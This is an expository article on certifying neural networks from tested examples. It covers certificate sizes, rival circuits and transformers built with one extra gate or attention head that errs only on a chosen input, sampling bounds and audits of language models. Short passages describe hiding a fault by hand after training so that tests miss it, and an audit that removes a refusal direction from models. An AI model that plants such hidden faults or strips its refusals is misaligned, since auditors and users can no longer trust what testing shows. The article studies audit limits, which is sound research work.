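The size of a trace also depends on what the auditor records. Each output of the arithmetic network fits in one byte, so a list of 20,000 outputs in an agreed order takes 20,000 bytes, while the full trace takes 8 MB. Both cover the same tested inputs, but the list omits the intermediate steps, so a reader who doubts an output has to run the network again. Ordinary file compression would also shrink the full trace without losing information.

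A trace may also be smaller because less happened or the auditor checked less. One of the agents in Hu and colleagues' study stops searching once it has found evidence for its answer. It makes 5.34 tool calls per task instead of 7.91 and would normally leave a shorter log, but that log is not a more efficient proof. The auditor of the arithmetic network could halve the trace to 4 MB by testing 10,000 inputs instead of 20,000. If all the answers are correct, the longer trace proves that the network is right on at least 6.1% of its domain, and the shorter one proves this for only half as many inputs.

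The extreme case is a program that ignores the network and always returns 0. Wu and colleagues list it as a valid verifier, because no network has an accuracy below zero. Its trace is almost empty and would be the same for a network that gets every answer wrong.

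## How many tested examples would amount to a proof?

The auditor in the invented record found no errors in 20,000 examples. An auditor who knows nothing about the network must test all 327,680 inputs to prove it exact, because an untested input could have any output. Fewer tests can be enough if the auditor knows something that limits what the network might compute.

Suppose the auditor knows that a function of one number x has the form ax + b. Two correct examples then prove it right for every x, because only one straight line passes through two points. If the function may also contain a single ReLU, as in ax + b + c·relu(x − k), no finite number of examples is enough, because the bend at k might lie beyond the largest number tested and every example could still be correct.

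### Certificate size

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, define the number of examples needed. Let f* be the target, the function that the specification requires, and let H be a class of functions that the network might compute, with f* among them. Every other member of H is a rival. A set S of tested inputs from a finite domain D is a certificate if every rival gives a wrong output somewhere in S. The certificate size is the number of inputs in the smallest such set:

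cert(f*, H) = min { |S| : every h in H that equals f* on S also equals f* on all of D }.

If the network belongs to H and is right on all of S, it cannot be a rival, so it is exact on D. Besides the test results, this proof needs a theorem that every rival gets at least one example in S wrong, and a good reason to believe that the network belongs to H.

Learning theorists have long studied this number as the size of the smallest teaching set. *Modal Fragments* (2026) describes such a set as one from which a diligent student with unlimited computing power could derive the target. If the target could be any formula built from AND and NOT over n input bits, the student needs all 2ⁿ examples.

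### Four examples for eight inputs

A smaller class can require far fewer tests. A threshold gate multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3 computes the AND of three bits, which is 1 only for the input 111. Let H be the set of all functions that a single threshold gate can compute.

The four examples 111, 110, 101 and 011 are now enough. Suppose a gate outputs 1 on the first and 0 on the other three. Its sum reaches the threshold at 111 but not at 110, so the weight of the third bit must be positive. The other two comparisons show the same for the first and second bits. Each of the four untested inputs can be made from 110, 101 or 011 by changing one or both of its 1s to 0. This lowers a sum that was already too small, so the gate correctly outputs 0 on all four.

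The same reasoning works for any number of bits. The AND of 64 bits needs 65 examples, although there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs. Anthony (2026), in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, explains that among functions of n bits that a single threshold gate can compute, every certificate needs at least n + 1 examples, and proves that the average size of the smallest certificate is at most 2n. An input must be in the certificate exactly when changing the output for that input alone gives another function that a single gate can compute. AND is one of the "nested" functions, such as x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), all of which need only n + 1 examples. Lozin, Razgon and colleagues (2017), in *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points*, disproved the conjecture that only nested functions reach this minimum.

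### Eight rivals with separate errors

If the class also includes circuits with two gates, the four examples are no longer enough. The table lists eight alternatives to AND, each wrong on only one input.

| Input | Correct output | Rival that errs only here | Gates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 | Always 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | x₁ AND x₂ | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | x₁ AND x₃ | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | x₂ AND x₃ | 1 |
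| 100 | 0 | 1 on 111 and 100 | 2 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 on 111 and 010 | 2 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 on 111 and 001 | 2 |
| 000 | 0 | 1 on 111 and 000 | 2 |

A test on 010 rules out only the rival in that row, because the other seven are right on 010. After seven tests on different inputs, one rival still agrees with AND on every input tested, so the auditor has to test all eight.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis use this argument in a general form, the disjoint-disagreement principle. Suppose H contains N rivals, and let Eᵢ be the set of inputs on which rival i is wrong. If each of these sets is nonempty and no two overlap, then one test exposes at most one rival, so cert(f*, H) is at least N. The bound holds even if each rival is wrong on many inputs and the auditor chooses the best possible tests, because it depends only on the errors not overlapping.

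When errors overlap, one test can expose several rivals, but finding the smallest certificate is then hard. Each input exposes some set of rivals, and the smallest certificate uses the fewest inputs whose sets together cover every rival. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a problem of this kind is NP-complete.

### One extra gate

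The two-gate rivals in the table are easy to build. For the input 010, the extra gate computes

c = 1 if x₂ − x₁ − x₃ ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

Only 010 reaches this threshold. The output gate then tests whether x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 3c ≥ 3. When c is 0, it computes the ordinary AND. On 010, c is 1 and the sum is 1 + 3 = 4, so the circuit wrongly outputs 1.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that the same construction works for any circuit of threshold gates, provided the class allows a depth of at least two, meaning that one gate may feed into another. Given a circuit of s gates that computes a function, one more gate can recognise any chosen input, and a large enough weight from this gate to the output gate makes the answer wrong only on that input. The added gate doesn't require a higher depth limit. Among circuits with s + 1 gates, the certificate size is therefore 2ⁿ, the whole domain.

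This holds for every function that s gates can compute, including those that were easy to certify before. The paper's example is the function that outputs 1 when exactly one bit is on or when all n bits are. It needs two gates, and its certificate among all two-gate circuits has n(n − 1)/2 + 2n + 2 examples, which is 2,146 for 64 bits. If the circuit may have a third gate, the certificate needs 2⁶⁴ examples.

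Threshold gates are powerful because each can read every input bit at once. If each gate can read at most two signals, recognising a pattern of t bits takes more gates. The theorem then requires 2t + 2 extra gates, and possibly some extra depth, to force 2ᵗ examples. Even so, 42 extra gates are enough to force more than a million examples.

The same construction works for the arithmetic network. Its inputs are bits, so an extra ReLU in the first hidden layer could output 1 on one chosen input and 0 on all others. An extra ReLU in the second layer could pass this signal on, and a large weight could then flip an output bit. Each of the 327,680 inputs therefore has a rival network, with one extra unit in each hidden layer, that differs from the original only on that input. The invented audit would detect 20,000 of these rivals and miss the other 307,680.

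### One extra attention head

Transformers need a separate proof, because threshold circuits can simulate them but nobody has shown that transformers can simulate every threshold circuit. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis study an idealised transformer with limited numerical precision, whose attention heads average the values at only the highest-scoring positions.

The extra head recognises a chosen pattern of bits by scoring each position. A position that differs from the pattern has a score of 2 and a value of 0, a position that matches has a score of 1 and a value of 1, and a position that the pattern leaves open has a score of 0. If any position differs, all the attention goes to differing positions and the head returns 0. If every bit in the pattern matches, the head returns 1, which overrides the network's answer.

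The construction adds one head to the last layer and six coordinates to the list of numbers stored at each position. Four coordinates label the position as matching, different or open. The other two each carry a copy of the head's result to the output. The construction uses two copies because subtracting the largest representable number only once might leave the network's score at exactly zero, which still counts as a 1.

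Every function that the original architecture can compute then needs at least 2ⁿ examples within the enlarged one, which has the same number of layers and the same precision. Today's transformers spread their attention over many positions instead of only the highest-scoring ones, so the theorem does not cover them directly.

### Certificates that allow some errors

An auditor might settle for a weaker conclusion, for example that the network is wrong on at most a share ε of its inputs. The tests then only have to expose rivals with an error rate above ε, and the auditor can choose the tests one at a time. Because each of these rivals is wrong on more than a share ε of the inputs, an input exposes more than that share of the rivals on average, and at least one input must match or exceed the average. The auditor tests that input, drops the exposed rivals and repeats with the rest. After k tests,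 fewer than |H| × (1 − ε)ᵏ rivals are left, so none are left once k reaches ln |H| / ε.

For a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions and an error rate of 1%, this comes to about 69,000 examples, however long the inputs are. But with 64-bit inputs, a network with a 1% error rate could still be wrong on about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ of them.

The formula is also of little use when the class of networks is large and the domain is small. The arithmetic network has 8,840 weights of 32 bits each, which allows up to 2²⁸²⁸⁸⁰ combinations. At 1%, the formula gives 19.6 million examples, about 60 times as many as the domain contains. Random sampling can bound the error rate of one given network without counting the networks in the class, but the bound has some probability of being wrong.

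The number of examples needed grows exponentially again if the auditor limits the number of errors rather than their share. Suppose the auditor accepts up to 1,000 wrong answers on 64-bit inputs. The inputs can be divided by their first 53 bits into 2⁵³ blocks of 2,048. In each block, one of the two possible outputs is wrong for at least half the inputs, and the extra gate can force that output on the whole block. This produces a rival with at least 1,024 errors, more than the auditor accepts. To rule out every such rival, the auditor must test at least one input from each block, and because the blocks do not overlap, that takes at least 2⁵³ examples, or about 9 × 10¹⁵.

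### Transformers that passed every check

The theorems use deliberately constructed rivals. To find out how ordinary training errors are distributed, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained 150 small transformers at each of three bit lengths to check additions. Each network receives two n-bit numbers and a proposed sum, and must accept the sum if it is correct and reject it otherwise. Each has four layers and about 205,000 parameters. During training, the networks also received the correct carries and column sums, which makes the task easier to learn.

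The researchers held back a quarter of all pairs of numbers for testing. Each pair provided one example with the correct sum and n + 1 examples with one bit of the sum flipped. They accepted a network only when it made no errors on two fixed checks, one with training pairs and one with validation pairs. At 10 bits, each check had 240,000 examples. The researchers then ran each accepted network on all the held-out examples.

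| | 8 bits | 10 bits | 12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted networks | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Held-out examples | 163,840 | 3,145,728 | 58,720,256 |
| Networks with errors | 1 | 10 | 44 |
| Errors per faulty network | 2 | 1 to 29 | 1 to 292 |
| Median errors | 2 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Fewest held-out examples that expose all faulty networks | 1 | 10 | 40 |

At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty networks made an error on the same held-out example, so exposing them all takes exactly ten examples. At 12 bits, no two of 40 of the 44 faulty networks shared an error, so exposing all 44 takes at least 40 examples, and 40 are enough. These numbers are certificate sizes for a very small class containing only the target and the networks the team happened to train. The ten examples might not expose an eleventh faulty network.

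The researchers could pick the ten examples only because they had already run every network on the whole held-out set. An auditor who doesn't know where the errors are, and draws examples at random without repeats, needs 3,010,601 of them, or 95.7% of the set, for a 95% chance of finding an error in each of the ten networks. The sample has to be this large because one network has a single error, and a random sample must cover 95% of the set to have a 95% chance of including it. The other nine networks raise the figure slightly.

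Knowing where errors tend to occur helps, but not enough. The team tried a smaller pool containing only the correct sums and sums with one of the three highest bits flipped. At 10 bits, this pool is a third of the size of the full set and still contains 65 of the 72 errors. But some networks have only one error in the pool, so auditors would again have to test at least 95% of it for a 95% chance of exposing every network with an error there. At 12 bits, one faulty network has no errors in the pool.

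Random testing was less likely to expose the faulty trained networks than the constructed rivals. The team also built a two-gate circuit that checks additions and, at 10 bits, 1,024 three-gate rivals. Each rival accepts any sum when the first number has one particular value, and a certificate needs at least 1,024 examples to expose them all. But each is wrong on about one input in a thousand, so by the paper's formula, 10,000 random inputs leave an average of 0.06 rivals unexposed. By contrast, a typical faulty transformer at 10 bits was wrong on five of 3.1 million held-out examples.

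The experiment doesn't prove that the other 140 networks at 10 bits are exact, because the held-out set omits the pairs reserved for training and validation and all sums with two or more wrong bits. Results at three bit lengths also don't show that certificates for trained networks grow exponentially. The rise from 1 faulty network to 44 may be partly due to the test, which had 358 times as many examples at 12 bits as at 8.

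### Faults in a single weight

Errors can also enter a network that was originally exact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took four of their certified networks and made 200 altered copies of each, changing one weight per copy. They set the weight to zero, reversed its sign, or raised or lowered it by 1. They then used the certification method to determine which copies were still exact, and tested the rest on 20,000 random inputs.

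| Network | Copies no longer exact | Missed by 20,000 random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 186 | 0 |
| Calendar | 172 | 1 |
| Routing | 158 | 29 |
| Luhn check digit | 51 | 12 |
| Total | 567 | 42 (7.4%) |

The same number of tests gives very different results because the faults affect different shares of the inputs. In the routing network, one unit may serve a single route. A route that fixes 20 bits of the address matches one address in 1,048,576, so 20,000 random addresses have about a 98% chance of missing it. The Luhn network probably has a similar weakness at extreme totals, such as 0, which occurs only when all sixteen digits are zero. A different test set of 40,000 card numbers still missed 11 of the 51 faulty copies.

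For the arithmetic network, random testing caught every faulty copy. If an auditor knew that the network was either the original or one of these 200 copies, passing this kind of test would prove it exact. The invented audit is the same size, but its auditor has no such list. The overall rate of 7.4% depends on which networks the team chose, so it is weak evidence about others.

### Knowledge that excludes rivals

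These lower bounds apply to an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs. An auditor who has the weights doesn't need to consider other functions, because the weights determine which function the network computes, but must still check whether that function meets the specification. The exhaustive checks and Marabou's proofs do this, so the theorems on certificate size do not apply to them. Even seeing some of the weights can help, as the zero weights in the routing network did.

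Training might also exclude most rivals, since a class usually contains many functions that training would never produce. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether this makes certification easier. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that it does. It compares two tasks, deciding whether a is at least b and deciding whether a is greater than b. The correct answers differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 4.3 billion pairs of random 32-bit numbers. A single chosen example, such as 7 and 7, can distinguish the tasks.

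Random training examples rarely include a pair of equal numbers. Swapping the two numbers and reversing every answer turns one task into the other, so a method that treats both numbers and both answers alike is equally likely to learn either task from examples without equal pairs. György and his co-authors prove that with fewer than about 2.1 billion random examples, such a method has at least a 1/4 probability of failing to learn the intended task. Training a standard fully connected network from symmetric random starting weights is one such method.

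Carefully chosen training examples can do much better, but which examples work depends on the training method. One method, the maximum-margin classifier, places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. György and colleagues prove that, for any function a single threshold gate can compute on d bits, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples makes this method learn the function exactly. They expect a multi-layer network trained on the same examples to do very poorly.

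*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves a similar result for networks. When the training data isolates the rule for each bit, logarithmically many examples are enough for a large ensemble to learn binary addition exactly with high probability. The proof assumes infinitely wide two-layer networks.

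An auditor who relies on such a theorem has to know how the developer trained the network. That may be hard to confirm, and a developer who wanted to hide a fault could add the extra gate by hand after training.

In the theory of exact learning, which Dana Angluin introduced in 1988, a learner may propose a function and ask for an input on which it is wrong. An auditor who could do this would need only one request for each of the ten faulty transformers, instead of three million random tests. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest using a trusted verifier to supply the counterexamples. Unlike the random tests, the verifier can use the network's weights to search for errors. If it finds none, the proof that the network is exact rests entirely on that search, and the tested examples add nothing to it.

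## What can a sample guarantee when it cannot prove exactness?

For many networks, a verifier's search would never finish, so the auditor has only the tested examples. If the auditor drew them at random, they can still support a statistical certificate that puts an upper bound on how often the network fails.

### The limit after a clean run

Let p be the failure rate, the probability that the network gives a wrong output on a randomly drawn input. One draw is correct with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the auditor rules out every p for which a clean run would have a probability below 5%. The remaining values satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05, or

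p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n. Three hundred draws without a failure give an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate.

The 20,000 clean draws in the invented record limit it to about 0.015%. The arithmetic network could therefore still be wrong on 49 of its 327,680 inputs. (The auditor drew 20,000 different inputs, which is slightly better than independent draws and lowers the number to 47.)

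The 95% describes the sampling method, since any particular network either has more than 49 wrong inputs or doesn't. If it has more, at least 95% of samples of this size will contain an error, which the auditor will notice. The remaining samples, at most 5%, contain no error, so the network passes even though it exceeds the limit.

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% changes the limit from 3/n to 4.6/n, and raising it to 99.9% changes it to 6.9/n, so even 99.9% confidence takes only 2.3 times as many draws for the same limit. Lowering the limit itself takes many more draws, because a limit ten times as low needs ten times as many. Pushing it below a single wrong input would take about 980,000 independent draws, three times the size of the domain, and would still leave a 5% chance of error, which the complete check does not.

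Measuring a nonzero failure rate takes far more samples than bounding the rate when no failures appear. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) considers a verifier that decides whether a rate is below a threshold, with a tolerance η on the rate and a probability δ of a wrong answer. This is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. With a threshold of 10%, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence, the usual estimate needs more than 55 million samples, or over 1,083 hours of GPU time for a large image network. At the same confidence, 4,603 draws with no failures are enough to show that a failure rate is at most 0.1%. The number of samples grows with 1/η² in the first calculation and with 1/η in the second. The paper's tool, PROVERO, tests hypotheses about the threshold instead of estimating the rate,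 which takes far fewer samples in practice.

### How the limit breaks

The limit applies to the distribution the auditor drew from. Suppose the routing network sends one route to the wrong port, and the route fixes 20 bits of the address. A uniform draw has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of hitting that route, so 20,000 draws will probably all miss it. If the route leads to a server that receives half of all traffic, the network misdirects that half. An auditor who knows that no input is more than ten times as common in use as in the test can multiply the limit by ten, to 0.15%. Without such knowledge, the test gives no limit for actual use.

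The draws must also be independent. Someone who runs a language model 100 times on each of 200 problems has 20,000 results but only 200 independent problems, so the limit for new problems is about 1.5%, a hundred times what it would be with 20,000 independent problems.

The model has to stay the same throughout. If the developer replaces it after 10,000 of the 20,000 draws, only the last 10,000 test the new version, and the limit doubles to 0.03%. If the developer updates the model after the audit, the new version has no limit unless the developer can show that the update preserves the outputs. A model that remembers earlier inputs causes a similar problem, since its behaviour in the test may depend on the order of the questions.

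The limit also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether each output is acceptable. If the judge misses half of all wrong outputs, the limit doubles to 6/n, because finding no errors in n outputs only shows that the rate of errors the judge notices is below 3/n. If the same mistaken assumption affects both the judge and the network, the judge accepts every error that results from it, at any sample size.

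Finally, the auditor needs a rule for when to stop. The auditor can stop at any point in an unbroken clean run without weakening the guarantee, because a network can pass with too low a limit only by surviving a certain number of draws in a row from the start, which happens less than 5% of the time. But restarting after an error invalidates the guarantee if the auditor reports only the final clean run. For example, reporting "at most 0.1%" requires 2,995 clean draws, and a network that fails on 0.2% of inputs has a 0.25% chance of passing one such test. If the auditor restarts after every error, that network is certain to pass eventually, after about 200,000 draws on average.

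### Freedom to look and to choose

Developers usually look at test results many times and keep the version that does best. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) studies this practice for language models that solve a problem several times and return the most common answer. The developer has to choose a recipe, which consists of a prompt, the number of solutions and other settings.

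Ordinary upper limits on error are too low when applied to the recipe that scored best. In one simulation, 128 recipes each had a true error rate of 50%. The best recipe's measured error rate on 256 examples was only 41.9%, and a standard 95% upper limit was at or above the true rate in only 38.8% of runs. The effect is smaller but still clear with real language models. With 25 recipes and 150 problems, the limit for the selected recipe was below its error rate on the remaining problems in 22.5% of random splits, instead of the intended 5%.

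Li and Long prove a limit that survives both kinds of freedom. Suppose the developer lists M recipes before seeing any results. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following is true for every recipe and every number of examples n at once:

kl(q‖p) ≤ [ln M + ln(2√n · n(n + 1)/δ)] / n,

where q is the observed error rate, p the true one, and

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This last quantity is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. The certificate is the largest p that satisfies the inequality.

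The term ln M accounts for the choice among the recipes, and the factor n(n + 1) accounts for the choice of when to stop. The proof assigns sample size n a share 1/(n(n + 1)) of the permitted error probability δ, and the shares 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. The chance that the limit fails at even one sample size is therefore at most δ, so the auditor may check the result after every example, continue after errors and stop at any time. Statisticians call such a guarantee anytime-valid. In the general theorem, the developer can also give some recipes more weight than others in advance, which makes the limit tighter for those recipes.

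For a single recipe with no errors in 20,000 examples, the formula gives a limit of 0.14%, or about 465 wrong inputs for the arithmetic network instead of 49. An auditor who plans to report only a run with no errors should use the simpler limit.

The table shows the audits on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and the harder MATH-500. Each audit had four to seven recipes. All limits are at 95% confidence. The last two columns come from other methods that Li and Long applied to the same results.

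| Problems and model | Examples | Observed errors | Errors on other problems | Li and Long's limit | Confidence sequence | Limit for a fixed sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, gpt-4.1-mini | 659 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.9% | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 659 | 6.2% | 7.3% | 14.4% | 9.8% | 9.6% |
| MATH-500, gpt-4.1-mini | 250 | 28.0% | 29.6% | 47.0% | 37.5% | 36.9% |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 250 | 30.0% | 26.8% | 49.1% | 38.2% | 39.0% |

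A confidence sequence, another anytime-valid method, gave tighter limits than the PAC-Bayes formula in all four audits. Its limits are almost the same as those for a sample size fixed in advance, so an audit can be free to stop at any time with little loss of tightness. The PAC-Bayes formula has the advantage of also covering weighted mixtures of recipes and very large or infinite families of them.

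All the runs with gpt-4.1-mini took 38,871 calls and cost only $14.28, and those with Qwen2.5-7B took only about 45 minutes on one GPU. An auditor who needed only a 15% limit on GSM8K could have stopped after 153 problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 493 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The examples must still be independent draws from the distribution of actual use, and the answer key must be right. The recipe includes the program that extracts the final answer from the model's text, so changing that program later creates a new recipe that the certificate doesn't cover. The list of recipes and any weights assigned to them must not depend on the test results. Li and Long set the weights for two of their comparisons after seeing earlier audits of the same data, and they do not present those results as certificates.

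### Betting on a claim about mechanism

Two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what experiments can establish about how a network computes its outputs.

Many of their experiments concern attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". If a second prompt repeats Mary's name instead of John's, the next word should be "John". The researchers run the model on the first prompt, but replace the outputs of a few heads at the last word with their outputs on the second. The trial succeeds if the model now gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary". A high success rate shows that these heads carry the information about which name comes next.

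Suppose the claim is that a certain set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time. One can test it like a bet. The auditor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.98/0.90 (about 1.089) after each success and by 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 after each failure. If the true success rate is 90%, the average factor is

0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1,

so the bet is fair, and at lower success rates it is a losing one. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the score then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the auditor continues. An auditor who accepts the claim once the score reaches 20 therefore wrongly accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, and needs no fixed sample size.

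If the heads really succeed 98% of the time, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.98 ln 1.089 + 0.02 ln 0.2 = 0.051 per trial. It has to reach ln 20, about 3, which takes about 58 trials. The factors 1.089 and 0.2 are best for a 98% success rate, but an auditor doesn't know the rate in advance. He and colleagues therefore average many such scores, so their tests take longer.

### The distance to the nearest falsifying mechanism

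The growth rate of 0.051 is an example of what the paper calls the information distance, D*. In general, let θ be the true mechanism and θ′ any mechanism that would make the claim false. The auditor can perform several experiments a, and spends a share wₐ of the trials on each. Then

D*(θ) = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ,θ ‖ Pₐ,θ′).

Here Pₐ,θ is the distribution of results that experiment a produces under θ, and KL is the average evidence that one trial gives for θ over θ′. The minimum picks out the false alternative that is hardest to distinguish from the truth, and the maximum picks the best plan of experiments against it. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, because the alternatives may come arbitrarily close without reaching it.)

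He and colleagues prove that any test that wrongly accepts a false claim with probability at most α, and is sure to accept the true one eventually, needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. An adaptive test approaches this minimum as α goes to zero. In the example, the nearest falsifying mechanism has a success rate of exactly 90%. If the true rate is 91% instead of 98%, D* falls to 0.00057 and the minimum rises from 58 trials to about 5,200. Close to the threshold, halving the gap makes the test about four times as expensive.

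The same formula gives the limit after a clean run, when the network in fact never fails. If the claim is that its failure rate is below p, the distance is −ln(1 − p), and the formula gives the number of clean draws calculated earlier. If the claim is that the network never fails, the nearest alternative is a network with the smallest possible failure rate. With uniform draws from the arithmetic network's domain, that rate is 1 in 327,680, which again gives about 980,000 draws. If errors could be arbitrarily rare, the distance would be zero.

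No test can certify a claim whose distance is zero. In the simplest case, a false alternative produces the same distribution of results as the truth. A test depends only on the results, so it accepts the claim with the same probability in both cases. That probability may be at most α when the claim is false, so it is also at most α when the claim is true, however many trials are run. The proof extends the argument to alternatives that come arbitrarily close to the truth.

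The paper gives an example with two networks of four units each. Every unit in the first network reads the other three, while the second passes information along a chain. In both, the output two steps later matches the input with probability 57.8% from every starting state. But the first network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has zero. Integrated information measures how much a network loses under the least damaging cut, and one theory identifies it with consciousness. Because the two networks match at this delay, no number of input–output trials there can certify that the first network's value is above zero. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

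A claim can also take many trials to test even when the true value exceeds it by a comfortable margin, because integrated information can jump after a tiny change to a network. In one series of networks, integrated information always exceeded the claimed value of 0.5 bits by about 0.4 bits, but each network lay closer to such a jump than the one before. The median number of trials needed to certify the claim rose from 24,000 to 176 million.

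### 223 audits with a price announced in advance

He and colleagues then audited seven language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks each. The typical claim was that some set of at most k heads has a success rate above a given threshold, which ranged from 50% to 98%. The team searched for promising sets, ran a pilot, and recorded each claim and the resources they expected its test to require before the first real trial.

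They registered 224 claims and audited all but one, which would have exceeded its budget. They certified 220, after 32 to 45,329 trials each. The number of trials fell within the registered range for 196 of these, or 89%. The ranges were meant to include it 80% of the time, so they were slightly too wide. Each certificate has its own 5% error probability, so a few of the 220 could be wrong. In a fresh sample, every certified set exceeded its threshold, though five did so by too little to be conclusive.

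The three remaining claims all concerned the smallest model and a threshold of 98%. Each audit used its full budget of 200,000 trials, and the observed success rates were between 98.04% and 98.10%. If the true rate is 98.04%, certification needs at least about 730,000 trials. At 98.10% the minimum is about 115,000, but the certified claims typically took three times their minimum, which here would exceed the budget. The audits were therefore inconclusive, and the claims may still be true.

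Many certificates take few trials, but that count excludes the search. All 220 certificates together took about 335,000 trials, while the search and the pilots took 8 million, although those trials ran faster because they reused stored calculations. Showing that nothing smaller works also takes many more trials. For one model with 3 billion parameters, 100 trials showed that three heads are enough to carry a country's capital, but showing that no pair of heads is enough took 331,456 because the auditor had to rule out every pair.

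Reading the success rates off a batch of prompts, without the sequential test, is less reliable. In experiments on six smaller models, the threshold was half a percentage point above what the best set of heads achieved, so the claim was false. This method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% even with 2,000. The sequential test accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 attempts.

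Another audit shows how much a guarantee depends on how answers are scored. It tested whether removing a single direction from a model's internal activations stops the model from refusing harmful requests more than 90% of the time. For the five models that normally refuse most such requests, 120 to 200 trials were enough to certify this. The scoring program counted an answer as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained one of 23 phrases, such as "I cannot", so a model that declined in other words would count as having complied. The requests came from a list of 572, and the certificate applies only to requests like those. A later run of the whole list replaced the estimate for those 572 requests with an exact count.

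### Uses that tolerate a known failure rate

Unlike an exact certificate, a clean sample does not rule out wrong inputs, and the chance of hitting one grows with use. Suppose a program uses the arithmetic network for 10,000 operations on random inputs. If the network has passed the complete check, all 10,000 results are correct. The invented record does not rule out a failure rate of 0.015%, and at that rate the chance of at least one wrong result is 78%. An attacker who finds one of the 49 possible wrong inputs can also use it every time.

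A sample is enough when the harm depends on how often failures occur and the auditor can draw inputs from the relevant source. Baluta and colleagues mention proposed road-safety standards that would limit how often self-driving cars' perception systems fail. The researchers report getting results within an hour for large image networks, in cases where exact verifiers reached no conclusion.

For some uses, the failure rate is a better measure than an exact proof. Randomized smoothing is a defence that adds random noise to an image many times and returns the label the network gives most often. Suppose network A makes no errors on images very close to the original but mislabels most of the noisy versions, while network B mislabels one very close image but labels most noisy versions correctly. An exact proof of robustness to very small changes would succeed only for A, even though B is the network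 that gives the right answer with smoothing.

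## What does coverage add to a count of examples?

The invented audit record lists 20,000 examples and a coverage of 6.1%, measured against the total number of inputs in the domain. Auditors also report coverage of the cases in a proof, the neurons in a network or the steps in a log. The percentage depends on which total is used, because the same tests can cover all of one and almost none of another.

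### The share of the domain

A random sample of 20,000 different inputs has a 93.9% chance (307,680/327,680) of leaving out any particular input. If the arithmetic network had exactly one wrong input, this audit would probably miss it. With ten wrong inputs, the chance of missing them all is 53%. With 47 it is about 5%, which is why the limit after a run that found no errors was 47 wrong inputs.

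That limit, expressed as a failure rate, depends almost entirely on the number of draws. The routing network has about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so 20,000 draws cover less than 0.0005% of its domain, but if none of them produces an error, they limit its failure rate to the same 0.015%. Coverage matters only when it is large. If the auditor tested half of the arithmetic network's domain without an error, accounting for coverage would lower the limit on the number of wrong inputs from 5 to 4.

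The percentage also doesn't show which inputs the auditor chose. Additions make up 20% of the arithmetic network's domain, so an auditor who tests every addition reaches 20% coverage and proves that the network adds correctly. A random 20% of the domain almost certainly leaves gaps in all five operations, so it proves none of them correct.

Without further knowledge of the network, only 100% coverage proves the claim about the whole domain. When the domain is continuous, any finite number of tests covers 0% of it, so an auditor who wants a meaningful percentage has to count something else.

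### The share of cases

Checking every case proves a claim about the whole domain if there is also a proof that the cases together include every input and that one check settles each case. Both were true of the routing network's 2²⁰ address patterns.

It is easy to divide the whole domain into cases, but one check may not settle a whole case. The arithmetic network has five operations, so one example of each covers 100% of the operations but shows almost nothing about the other 327,675 inputs. Similarly, one test in each linear region of a ReLU network would cover every region, but the output could still break a limit elsewhere in a region.

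Checking only the corners of a region can be enough, depending on the claim. The absolute-value network, relu(x) + relu(−x), outputs 1 at both ends of the interval from −1 to 1. The function is convex (its graph never bends downwards), and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so these two tests prove that the output is at most 1 throughout the interval. Both test results also fit the claim that the output is at least 0.5, but that claim is false because the output at x = 0 is 0.

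*Input and Horizon Dependent Structural Fidelity in Chunk Coupled Spiking Networks* (Li, 2026) provides a larger example. In a spiking network, a unit sends a brief pulse, or spike, when its voltage reaches a threshold. Li asked how far certain connection weights can change before any spike in a 30-millisecond simulation changes. Each test concerned a box, which contains every combination of one or two adjustments to the weights up to a given size.

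To certify a box, Li's program calculates upper and lower limits for the voltage of each affected unit in each of 300 time steps. The limits allow for every set of weights in the box and for rounding. If the limits stay on the correct side of the threshold throughout, and the other steps of the simulation stay the same, no weights in the box can change a spike.

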